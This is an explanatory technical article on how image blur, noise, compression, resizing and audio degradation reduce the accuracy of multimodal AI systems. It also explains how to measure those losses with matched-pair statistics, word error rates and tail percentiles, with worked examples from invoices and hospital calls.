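# Dependability of Multimodal AI under Varying Image Quality, Audio Noise and Document Structure

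## From source material to answer, and how losses are measured

Multimodal AI systems accept images, speech or documents alongside typed text, and most answer in text. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes a reply. A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript. Companies use these systems to read invoices, search scanned archives, take notes on medical consultations and answer phone calls. Their performance depends on the source material as well as the model. For example, a system may read the total correctly from a sharp photograph of an invoice but misread it from a blurred one, even when a person can read both.

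The variation discussed here has ordinary causes, such as shaky hands, cheap microphones, merged table cells and software that shrinks pictures to save money. Deliberate attacks are a different problem because an attacker searches for the worst case, crafting an input to make the model fail.

### An invoice and a phone call

Suppose a clerk photographs a paper invoice with a phone and uploads it to an accounts system, where a vision-language model fills in the supplier, the date and the total. If the page is A4 and fills the frame of a 12-megapixel camera, each millimetre of paper spans 13 or 14 pixels, and a digit two millimetres tall spans about 27. Hand movement blurs the image, poor light adds speckle, glare wipes out a patch of the page and a fold hides a line. Later steps can guess at what the camera failed to record, but they can't recover it.

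The phone then compresses the picture. JPEG, the usual format, divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores the fine detail in each block more coarsely than the broad shading. Strong compression creates halos around the edges of characters and can close the small gap that separates a 6 from an 8. If the clerk sends the photograph through a messaging app first, the app may compress it again.

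Preprocessing comes next and covers everything the system does to the file before the model receives it, including straightening, cropping, format conversion and resizing. If the system shrinks the photograph to 1,024 pixels on its longer side, the digit's height drops from 27 pixels to seven.

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in the most common open-source design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of features, one for each small patch. A projector, a lightweight connecting network, maps each feature into the numerical space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens together with the tokens of the question. With patches 14 pixels on a side, a common size, each token in the invoice example covers about four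 millimetres of paper, enough for two or three digits. If the features for that patch are the same for 426 and 420, the language model cannot tell the two apart. Training does little to prevent this directly. Parikh and colleagues point out that the usual method keeps the encoder frozen and scores only the final text, so the visual features get no supervision of their own.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and it will produce a plausible total whether or not the visual tokens contain one. Where the image evidence is weak, it fills the gap with expectations learned from other text. The result is invented content (often called hallucination in the literature), meaning fluent output that nothing in the source supports. Unlike a smudge on a photocopy, a wrong digit in a typed field does not look like an error, so it is harder for a checker to spot.

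Sound goes through a similar chain. Suppose a doctor rings a ward and says "do not give ten milligrams" while standing some way from the phone in a room with hard walls, as a trolley rolls past. A conventional telephone line samples the signal 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". The receiving system may run a noise suppressor, which can remove quiet consonants along with the noise. It may also run a voice activity detector, which picks out the stretches that contain speech and can clip the beginning of a word. Long recordings may be cut into pieces, sometimes in the middle of a phrase. Many recognisers take 16,000 samples a second, so the system converts the telephone signal to that rate, but this doesn't restore the missing frequencies. An encoder then turns short slices of sound into features, and a decoder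 or language model writes the words.

Often a second model then uses the transcript, for example to write a summary for the patient's record. This arrangement, in which one model transcribes or parses the source and another works on the resulting text, is called a cascade. The second model never receives the audio, so if "not" is missing from the transcript, the summary will recommend the dose without any sign of uncertainty.

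These causes fall into two groups, depending on who controls them. Source conditions are the state of the image, recording or document when it reaches the system, such as blur, background noise or a merged table cell. Pipeline configuration is the settings and steps between the source and the model's answer, such as resizing, denoising, file conversion and the wording of the prompt. The same JPEG damage is therefore a source condition if it comes from the clerk's phone, but a matter of configuration if it comes from the upload portal. An operator can change the configuration quickly, but can only refuse a bad source, ask for another, or accept the risk.

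Source conditions and pipeline configuration also interact, so test results from one installation are a poor guide to another. A blur that spreads each point of the page over four pixels of the original photograph spreads it over about one pixel once the system has shrunk the picture to 1,024 pixels. The resize already removes most of the detail that the blur would have destroyed. A test at full resolution might therefore find a large loss from blur, while the same test after the resize might find almost none, but with lower accuracy throughout. Each performance figure therefore applies to a particular combination of source conditions and pipeline configuration. A system's tested range is the set of combinations for which someone has measured its performance.

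### Accuracy, robustness and dependability

Accuracy is how often a system is right, and robustness is how little its accuracy falls when conditions get worse. A more robust system can still be less accurate. Suppose one invoice reader gets 95% of totals right on clean pages and 80% on blurred ones, while a competitor gets 84% and 78%. The competitor is more robust, since it loses 6 points rather than 15, but it is less accurate on both kinds of page. Even a system that is always wrong counts as perfectly robust, because its accuracy cannot fall. Robustness figures help to diagnose problems and predict what happens when conditions get worse still, but a buyer also needs to know the accuracy under each condition.

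Dependability concerns the whole system and requires evidence that the system can be trusted. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the original definition as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It adds a second definition, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. According to the paper, a specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of faults and a given environment of use. "95% accurate" is inadequate because it omits the severity of failures, the classes of faults and the environment. An adequate specification could say that a system "misreads the total on fewer than one in a thousand flat, evenly lit phone photographs, and passes all other photographs to a clerk". If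 testing confirms that it does, there is reason to trust the system.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures, which fit the chain above. Blur is a fault from outside the system. The misread digit it causes is an error, a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs when the system delivers the wrong total to whoever pays the bill. Many errors don't lead to failures. If the software adds up the line items and finds that they don't match the total, it can hold the invoice back, and the misreading takes up only two minutes of a clerk's time. Such checks can make a service built on a mediocre model more dependable than one built on an excellent model without them.

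### Scoring a transcript or a page

The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate (WER). A scoring program aligns the transcript with the words actually spoken, using the alignment that needs the fewest corrections, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words spoken. Lower is better. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, researchers usually count characters instead and report a character error rate.

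Suppose the recogniser in the hospital example transcribes "do not give ten milligrams" as "do give ten milligrams". One of the five words is deleted, so the WER is 20%, but the instruction now means the opposite. "Do not give ten milligram" also scores 20%, although its meaning is unchanged. "Don't give ten milligrams" means exactly what the doctor said, but it scores 40% because it contains one substitution and one deletion. (Many scoring programs avoid this by expanding contractions first.) Real systems also make errors that reverse the meaning. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the speech test set WildASR, reports "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't".

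WER can also exceed 100%, because invented words add to the numerator but not to N. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript has "yes thank you for calling", the WER is 400%. An average well above 100% strongly suggests that a system has been writing text nobody spoke.

For documents, the corresponding score is normalised edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the system's text into the correct text, divided by the length of one of the texts, usually the longer. Zero means the texts are identical, and one means they have essentially nothing in common. Researchers often reverse the scale and report a score out of 100, so that higher is better.

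*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces the PureDocBench collection of test pages, illustrates a weakness of normalised edit distance. A parser, a model that turns a page into machine-readable text, read the total on a shipping document as USD 420,370.00 instead of USD 426,370.00. Over the 14 characters of that amount, the normalised edit distance is 1/14, or about 0.07. Over a page of 2,000 characters, it would be 0.0005, a score of 99.95 out of 100, even though the total is wrong by USD 6,000. The page was clean, so poor source quality did not cause the error, and the parser correctly copied the same amount where it was written out in words.

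Edit distance can also overstate errors. If a system reads every word of a two-column page correctly but outputs the right column first, the distance over the whole page is large. The wrong order scrambles a contract clause that runs from one column to the next, but it doesn't affect a search for a name. Tables need separate scores that compare the arrangement of cells as well as their text. For invoice totals, the most informative score is probably the share of documents on which the amount is exactly right.

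### Three ways to build a test

There are three main ways to obtain damaged material for testing. The easiest is to damage clean material by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established this approach for images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced a test set called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The 75 resulting versions cover four families of corruption: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. They tested networks that had not trained on these corruptions, because they wanted to learn how networks perform on unfamiliar damage.

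Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that served as the yardstick. For a network f and a corruption c,

CE = (sum of f's error rates on c over severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates on c over severities 1 to 5)

and the average of this corruption error over the 15 types is the headline figure. A second version subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rate at each severity before dividing. The first formula compares accuracy on damaged images, and the second compares how far each network falls. The difference mattered straight away. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a much better network, the error rate on clean images dropped from 43.5% to 23.9% and the average corruption error from 100 to 76.7. By the second measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change across those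 generations of networks. The newer ones were more accurate on damaged images because they were more accurate on all images, and they did not degrade more gracefully.

Those networks are obsolete, but the protocol is still in use. Parikh and colleagues apply the same families of corruption to the images in current multimodal benchmarks. A major advantage of the protocol is control: the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much, can increase the severity step by step, and can see where accuracy starts to drop quickly. The same approach works for sound, where a program can add echo, telephone coding or gaps to a recording without changing the correct transcript.

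Computed damage is not fully realistic, which can make a test too easy or too hard. It is usually applied one type at a time, whereas a bad photograph tends to be dark, blurred and compressed at once. Mixing noise into a quiet recording also does not reproduce the way people raise their voices in a noisy room. These differences make the test too easy, or at least different from real conditions. However, *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats a later objection that ImageNet-C and its relatives underestimate robustness in many applications, because they assume that the model has no prior knowledge of the corruption even when it meets the same one repeatedly. A company whose scanner leaves a streak down every page, for example, knows about the streak and can adapt to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by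 how often they occur in the world, but their headline figure gives fog, frost and motion blur equal weight, which does not match the mix of damage found in invoices. They also saved the test images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image "with noise" in ImageNet-C also has a little compression damage.

Physical recapture avoids part of this problem. The experimenter prints a known page and photographs it, sometimes after photocopying it, or photographs the page on a screen. For sound, the experimenter can play a recording in a room and record it again from across the room. The damage comes from real lenses, paper and loudspeakers in their natural combinations, and the correct answer is still known from the original. But recapture takes more labour and gives the experimenter less control. Angle, lighting and focus all change together from one shot to the next, so the experiment measures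 the overall effect of photographing a page and cannot easily separate the causes. Some recaptures are also too damaged to use. Human reviewers could not reliably check the text in 83 of the 1,475 PureDocBench recaptures. We learn nothing about a model from its failure on such a page, except perhaps that it should have declined to answer.

Neither method measures how often each kind of damage occurs in practice. That requires material collected in the field, such as last month's actual invoices or a sample of real calls. Field material contains combinations of damage that no experimenter thought of, in their true proportions. It can also expose mistakes in the other two methods. Tay and colleagues compared recordings of real children with computer-generated child speech made from the same transcripts, and one widely used recogniser had an error rate of 3.7% on the artificial speech and 21.7%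 on the real recordings.

Field material rarely comes with a clean copy for comparison. If a system does worse on blurred invoices than on sharp ones, blur may be the reason, or the blurred invoices may come from delivery drivers whose suppliers use small type and odd layouts. The correct answers are also uncertain, because human labellers have to work them out from the same bad photographs. It is therefore sensible to combine field samples with controlled tests. If a controlled test shows that a certain degree of blur lowers accuracy by 7 points, and a field sample shows that one invoice in ten has about that much blur, then blur lowers accuracy by roughly 0.7 points across all invoices, and by 7 points for the people who send the blurred ones.

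### What matched pairs buy

The 7 points in that example can only be measured with a matched pair design, which scores a clean and a degraded version of the same content against the same correct answer. Both versions have the same layout, type size and difficulty, and go through the same pipeline configuration, so any difference between the answers comes from either the degradation or chance. Comparing a set of clean documents with a different set of blurred ones does not support this conclusion, because the documents may differ in other ways too.

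Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Suppose the model is tested on 400 images, each in a clean and a blurred version, and answers as follows.

| | Blurred: right | Blurred: wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: right | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Clean: wrong | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 292 | 108 | 400 |

Forty answers go from right to wrong under blur and 12 go from wrong to right. The net loss is 28 in 400, or 7 points (80% to 73%). To find the uncertainty, give each image a difference d: +1 if blur spoiled the answer, −1 if blur repaired it, and 0 if nothing changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference as

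SE = √(Var(d) / n)

He wrote it for two models answering the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model under two conditions. Here 52 of the 400 differences are non-zero, so the average of d² is 0.13. Subtracting the square of the average loss, 0.07², leaves a variance of about 0.125. The standard error is √(0.125/400), or 1.77 points, and the 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 1.77, or about 3.5 to 10.5 points.

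If the experimenter had kept only the two totals, 80% and 73%, and treated them as separate samples, the interval for the difference would have run from about 1.1 to 12.9 points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would then take about 1,140 images in each condition. Pairing needs fewer images because an image that is easy when clean tends to be easy when blurred, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for model evaluations generally, and there seems to be little reason not to use it, since it only requires keeping the score for every item.

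McNemar's test gives a simple yes-or-no verdict using only the cases that changed. With 40 changes one way and 12 the other, the statistic is (40 − 12)²/(40 + 12), or 15.1, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance about once in ten thousand trials. When few cases change, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant called mid-p over the exact conditional version, which is overly cautious. But the interval is usually more useful than the verdict, because a buyer wants to know whether the loss is nearer 4 points or 10.

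One problem with these counts is that many models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change even when the image does not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a null test, which samples the same model twice with nothing altered and measures how much the output changes. If two runs on the clean invoices produced ten flips in each direction, most of the 12 apparent repairs in the table would be noise, and so would some of the 40 losses. The net loss of 28 would still hold, since random flips go both ways about equally often.

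Similar items cause a problem that is harder to notice. Four hundred photographs of 40 invoices do not give 400 independent results, because a system that fails on one supplier's layout will fail on all ten photographs of that invoice. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. The remedy is to treat each invoice or speaker as the unit when calculating the standard error. Underestimates seem to be common. The disposition-drift paper cites research by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An error of that size would widen the ±3.5 points above to between ±6 and ±9, and at the upper end one could no longer conclude that blur did any harm.

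A small experiment by Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, shows two further difficulties. Erol blurred 100 images that a large and a small model had both answered correctly, and each model lost 3 points. The difference between them was far from significant (p = 0.68). But the two models can have differed on at most six images, and a loss of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true loss of about 0.6 to 8.5 points, so the result leaves open whether they are equally robust. Starting only from correct answers also biases the measured loss upward, because random changes can turn right answers wrong but not wrong answers right.

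### Rare failures and the average

Even a precise average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed across recordings, which can matter more than the rate itself. For example, two speech systems tested on the same 100 recordings of 100 words would both have a WER of 5% if one made five errors in every recording and the other got every word wrong in five recordings but made no errors in the other 95. A reader could correct the first system's transcripts from context, but someone relying on the second would usually get a perfect transcript and occasionally lose a whole conversation.

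One response is to report the error rate for the worst results alongside the mean. Tay and colleagues did this for one audio model under increasing echo. They found that the overall error rate rose slowly, while the 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of recordings exceeds, rose faster. The percentile has to be high enough to include rare failures. In the example above, only one of the second system's recordings in twenty goes wrong, so its 90th percentile is zero and the failure appears only at higher percentiles.

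Rare failures also require large tests. Suppose a system badly misreads one invoice in 200. An accounts department that handles 20,000 invoices a month would make about 100 wrong payments. A test on 400 invoices would contain two such failures on average, but about 13% of the time it would contain none. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n with 95% confidence. For 400 invoices, that is 0.75%, or 150 invoices a month in this department. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 invoices without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used.

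Averages also hide how serious an error is. The deleted "not" and the missing plural each count as one word error, and the six-thousand-dollar digit counts as one character error. In PureDocBench, a model read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on a digitally degraded page but read it correctly on both the clean page and the physical recapture, which suggests that such errors don't depend only on how bad an image looks. Erol writes that "aggregate accuracy conceals the structure of failure". If particular failures would be serious, a tester has to name them in advance (a lost negation, a wrong dose, a changed amount), collect enough material in which they could happen, and count them separately.

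## Blurred, noisy and compressed images

Blur removes fine detail from an image, while noise adds detail that wasn't in the scene. JPEG compression does some of both. A vision encoder processes the image in small patches, and the right answer may depend on a stroke only three or four pixels wide, so the kind of damage matters as well as the amount.

### What reaches the encoder

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This hardly changes a large area of even colour, but it mixes a thin black stroke with the white paper on either side. In Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels. A pattern of light and dark stripes then keeps a fraction

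exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

of its contrast, where p is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. With σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29%, and stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%. The outline of a van survives this, but the phone number on its door may not. Motion blur averages along one direction only, so a sideways shake smears the upright strokes of letters and largely spares the horizontal ones.

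Image noise comes mostly from the random arrival of photons at the camera's sensor. A pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the signal is about √N times as large as the noise, and cutting the light to a quarter halves that ratio. The camera then amplifies the weak signal and the noise together, which produces speckle. If an encoder averages the brightness of the 196 pixels in a 14-by-14 patch, independent noise shrinks by a factor of 14, so the encoder can still tell sky from wall. Averaging helps much less with a stroke of text that covers only a dozen of those pixels, and a stray dark speck can look like a decimal point.

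Photographs taken in poor light are usually noisy as well as dark, and often blurred because the shutter stays open longer. Darkness alone does less harm because it scales all the pixel values down together, which leaves the pattern intact at least until different values round to the same number. Fog is similar, since it mixes each pixel with grey and lowers the contrast without moving the edges. Snow and rain hide parts of the scene and add bright marks.

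JPEG compression damages images by rounding. The software describes each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns, from flat grey to a fine chequerboard, then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. Patterns weaker than half a step disappear, which removes detail much as blur does. The rest end up slightly too strong or too weak, which causes the halos around characters. Rounding errors also differ between neighbouring blocks, so a faint grid appears. Unless the system resizes the picture first, every 14-pixel patch contains at least one of these block boundaries.

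### Embeddings draw together

The encoder turns the pixels into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for images with similar content. Erol cites research by Bao, Deng and He on how corruption affects the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders. They found that as the corruption gets worse, the spread of the embeddings shrinks both within and between classes of images. They call this "embedding variance collapse".

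A plausible reason is that damaged images have the damage in common. A blurred cat and a blurred dog have both lost the texture of their fur, and two noisy photographs contain the same kind of speckle whatever they show. Shrinkage alone need not cause errors, because a classifier that picks the nearest class would give the same answer if every distance halved. Errors appear when the differences between classes shrink faster than the differences within them, or become small compared with the random variation that noise adds. A language model may have a further problem because it learned to respond to differences of normal size and the shrunken ones are not rescaled, but this is conjecture. The finding concerns CLIP encoders, and it doesn't show how many of a complete vision-language model's mistakes have this cause.

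### Reading fails before recognition

Tests by Parikh and colleagues show how much the drop in scores from image corruption depends on the task. They used the four ImageNet-C families of corruption at severity levels 3 and 5. The table gives level 5 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, after some further conventional training.

| Benchmark | Task | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
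| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | Is a named object in the picture? | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 77.5 |
| VQAv2 | General questions about photographs | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| TextVQA | Questions about text in photographs | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 68.6 | 47.0 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 45.2 |

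Before the images are degraded, scores on the last four benchmarks are within about a point of each other, but blur lowers the score by 16.5 points on VQAv2 and 62.4 on OCRBench. Weather corruptions cause the smallest drop in every row, as one would expect if they mostly lower contrast.

POPE scores understate the effect of image corruption because the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing scores about 50. *ChEF* (2023), an early framework for evaluating multimodal models, similarly reports that corruption barely changed the raw accuracy of the models of that time but removed a significant part of their margin over random guessing. Blur removes about 31% of Qwen's margin over guessing on POPE, compared with 59% of its score on TextVQA, where guessing hardly ever works. Even after accounting for guessing, recognition holds up much better than reading.

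Most uploaded photographs are less degraded than level 5, which is severe. Parikh and colleagues also give level-3 results for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. Moderate blur reduced its TextVQA reading score by about a third, from 46.1 to 31.4, while noise reduced it to 42.0 and digital effects to 44.0. Its POPE score fell from 87.0 to 81.8 under blur. The digital-effects figure is only a rough guide to the effect of JPEG compression, because the test picks one of several digital effects for each image.

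The proposed remedy trains the model to recover clean visual features from damaged ones. It raised Qwen's TextVQA score under severe blur from 33.9 to 35.9, a gain of 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 on clean images. On GQA, which tests how objects in a scene relate, the gain was 6.8 points under blur and 4.4 on clean images. The training therefore seems to help with blurred scenes, but it can't restore letter strokes that the blur has removed.

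*Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically* (Urbanski and Peters, 2025) shows more clearly how accuracy falls as image damage increases. The experiment used 720 university-entrance questions, laid out as page images at 300 dots per inch, and 21 damaged copies of each: seven levels of blur, seven of noise combined with darkening, and seven of perspective distortion. All three models tested coped with low levels of damage, then deteriorated suddenly at some higher level. Noise with darkening did less harm than blur or distortion. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2024, lost significant accuracy only under heavier blur. At the heaviest blur setting, where the text was practically illegible to a person, it still answered about as well as the two smaller models did on unblurred pages.

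That last result probably overstates the model's ability. Digitally blurring a clean page leaves faint but regular traces of the original strokes, and sensor noise would hide many of them in a real photograph. The questions also came from publicly available exams, so some may have been in the model's training data, and the model may have needed only fragments to recognise them.

Blur should also make counting less accurate, because counting depends on the gaps between neighbouring objects and blur fills them in. The evidence for this is weaker than for reading. The MME benchmark includes counting but combines it with many other tasks, such as identifying whether objects are present and where they are. Qwen's total MME score fell from 2,279 to 1,754 under level-5 blur, but it is unclear how much of that drop came from counting.

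### Damage that looks mild

The largest of the recent tests, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), suggests that looking at a picture is an unreliable way to judge the risk. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three levels, to the images of two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench mostly tests what is in a picture, while MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with ten options each. The main comparison covers nine open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including Molmo2 (technical report, 2026). A later version of the paper for the ICML conference extends the test to 15 models. How far the results apply to the largest commercial systems is an open question.

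Strongly darkening the images lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points on average. Glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1 points at its lowest level. Enlarging the image or warping it elastically did the most harm, with losses of up to 34 points. Noise and compression usually did much less, even when the images looked bad. Saxena and colleagues suggest that encoders depend on the arrangement of pixels within each patch, which darkening preserves and glass blur scrambles. Their explanation fits the mechanics above, but they didn't test it directly.

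Glass blur also did the most harm at its low level and the least at its high level. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that how severe a corruption looks can differ from how difficult it is for the model, but the settings for glass blur may not run from mild to severe as intended. Comparing "low" glass blur with "high" darkening also depends on where the experimenters set each scale, because the two share no common unit. The safer conclusion is that a system that reads small text needs testing on each kind of damage separately, since most mild damage is harmless but a few kinds are not. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the low-level corruptions lowered the MMBench score by a point or less.

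### Does a better model degrade less?

Erol reports that tests on MMRobust-Bench, which has 14 corruptions and seven benchmarks, showed only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. If this is true, buyers could learn little from a high score on clean images about how a model performs on bad ones. But the source is hard to trace because Erol lists it as a 2024 preprint with no identifying number, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

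The scores that Saxena and colleagues publish allow a rough check. They count a severe failure whenever a corruption lowers a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Across their nine models, the correlation between clean accuracy and the rate of severe failures works out at about −0.70 on MMBench, so the more accurate models tended to fail less often. On MMMU-Pro it is about +0.27, a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Nine models are too few for either figure to be precise (the 95% interval for MMBench runs from about −0.93 to −0.07), but together they suggest that the relationship depends on the task and that "weakly correlated" is too simple a summary.

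Model family seems to matter more than size. Qwen3-VL had a severe-failure rate of 3.8% on MMBench at both 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, while the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 had a rate of 9.8%. Strong shot noise, which comes from counting photons, lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 by 12.9 points and those of the Qwen models by about 5.

Many companies want to run these models on phones, which means using a small model or storing a larger one's parameters with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. Erol's blur experiment, in which both models lost 3 of 100 images, compared a small model, SmolVLM2, which has half a billion parameters in 16-bit form, with a larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, quantised to 4 bits. The two differ in size, numerical precision and design, so even a clear gap between them could not have been attributed to any one of these differences.

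To separate the causes, Erol reran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16 bits. It got 97 of the images right both before and after blurring. The 4-bit version also got 97 right after blurring, and it had started from 100 only because Erol had picked images that it answered correctly. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that quantisation did any harm, although Erol concludes that it makes the model more sensitive to blur. The blur was also gentle. Its nominal standard deviation was 2 pixels, but the averaging window was only five pixels across, which reduces the effective value to about 1.3.

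### When damage appears to help

Some studies have found that scores stay the same or rise when image quality falls. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on clean images and on versions with noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog. LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3 on clean images from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about figures, and between 24.1 and 24.8 on the damaged versions, an average gain of 1.08 points. The score of its successor, LLaVA-1.6, rose from 26.5 to 30.7 with fog but fell with both kinds of blur. Xing and colleagues call this the visual-quality paradox and suggest that damage can suppress irrelevant detail and focus a model on what is relevant.

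Chance explains some of these gains. MathVista's usual test subset has 1,000 questions, so a gain of 1.08 points would be about 11 questions. If damage changes 15% of the answers, which is a guess but not an extreme one, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points. All five damaged versions beat the clean one, but they are all compared with the same clean run, so one unlucky clean run would produce five gains. The 4.2-point rise with fog is harder to attribute to chance. Even if a fifth of the answers changed, it would be about three standard errors. Chance should produce a difference that large roughly once in 300 comparisons, and the table that contains it has 105.

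In *VLM-RobustBench*, the smallest Qwen3-VL model also scored higher on MMMU-Pro when averaged over all 133 corrupted settings than on clean images, by about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions. Saxena and colleagues argue that because they fixed their random seeds, irregularities in their results reflect true model behaviour, not sampling. Fixed seeds make a result repeatable, but another 532 questions could still give a different one. Cutting a benchmark down to save computing time increases this sampling error. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) offers a reduced version of its test with 50 questions for each capability. If a fifth of the answers change, the standard error for one capability is about 6 points.

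Questions that a model can answer without looking at the picture explain many of the flat scores. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images altogether. They define

visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy with no image

which averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The nine models averaged about 36% on MMMU-Pro, so they could have got roughly two-thirds of that score from the text alone. An image that tells the model nothing should then cost about 12 points, and milder damage will cost a point or two that is easily lost in the noise. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, make a related criticism. They argue that current datasets consist largely of samples that fail to separate one model from another, which hides real differences in robustness.

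This explains scores that stay the same, but not scores that rise. For scores to rise, the clean image would have to mislead the model on some questions, which could happen if the images that look best to people aren't the ones the model handles best. Xing and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for such a mismatch. The first is that LLaVA-1.5's attention, its internal weighting of different parts of the picture, became more concentrated as damage increased. But attention can concentrate on the wrong place, and they don't show that attention sharpened on the questions the model newly got right.

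Their other evidence is that software for restoring damaged images often failed to help. Some of those results look like faults in the experiment. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0.00 on the image questions of ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, for all five kinds of damage, which is worse than random guessing would do. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on another benchmark after restoration from each of the five kinds. The results that look sound are mixed. Restoring motion-blurred images raised Qwen's TextVQA score from 61.4 to 70.3, recovering more than half of the points lost to blur, but restoring defocused images did not help.

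The glass-blur and exam-page results show that people are poor judges of which damage will hurt a model. The claim that damage improves a model's understanding goes much further, and the evidence for it comes mainly from two older models that got about a quarter of the MathVista questions right. The stronger Qwen model scored no higher on damaged images than on clean ones on any of the seven measures. On TextVQA, all three models lost accuracy under all five kinds of damage. It is safer to assume that the paradox doesn't apply when these systems are used to read invoices or labels.

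### Admitting that a picture is unreadable

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that the image was unclear, but the tests above mostly give no credit for such warnings. Saxena and colleagues convert each reply into one of the available options and mark it right or wrong, so replying that the image is too unclear scores no better than guessing.

There is some indirect evidence that models tend to keep producing text when they cannot read an image. Under the heaviest blur, a version of LLaVA-OneVision, one of the smaller models that Urbanski and Peters tested, had an average word error rate above 100%. This suggests invented content, because blank transcripts or short apologies would have scored only about 100%. Urbanski and Peters also found that character error rates were only slightly lower than word error rates, and infer that the models got whole words wrong rather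 than single letters. Someone checking the transcripts for odd spellings would miss many such errors.

A model's internal confidence may not give a warning either. Erol calculated it from the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its answers. On 2,000 VQAv2 questions with undamaged images, the 4-bit Qwen model's answers all fell in the top confidence band, averaging 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. SmolVLM2's confidence varied more, and its most confident answers were right more often (72%, against 48% for all its answers). Erol didn't repeat the measurement on blurred images, but Qwen's confidence is unlikely to become informative on them, since it was already near its maximum for both right and wrong answers on undamaged images.

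## Image size and the visual token budget

Many systems shrink large images before encoding them, so even a sharp, well-lit photograph without compression damage can be unreadable by the time it reaches the model. More visual tokens take more computation, so developers and operators limit how many each image may use. This limit is part of the pipeline configuration, so operators who know about it can often raise it.

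### What shrinking does to a page

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type is 10/72 × 300, or about 42 pixels high. A lower-case "e" fills only about half of that height, because the type size includes room for the tallest and lowest parts of letters. If an upload portal caps the long edge at 1,500 pixels, the type shrinks to 42 × 1,500 / 3,508, or about 18 pixels. With a cap of 750, the type is about 9 pixels high and the "e" is four or five. The upright strokes of the letters, typically about a twelfth of the type size, are then thinner than one pixel and blend into grey.

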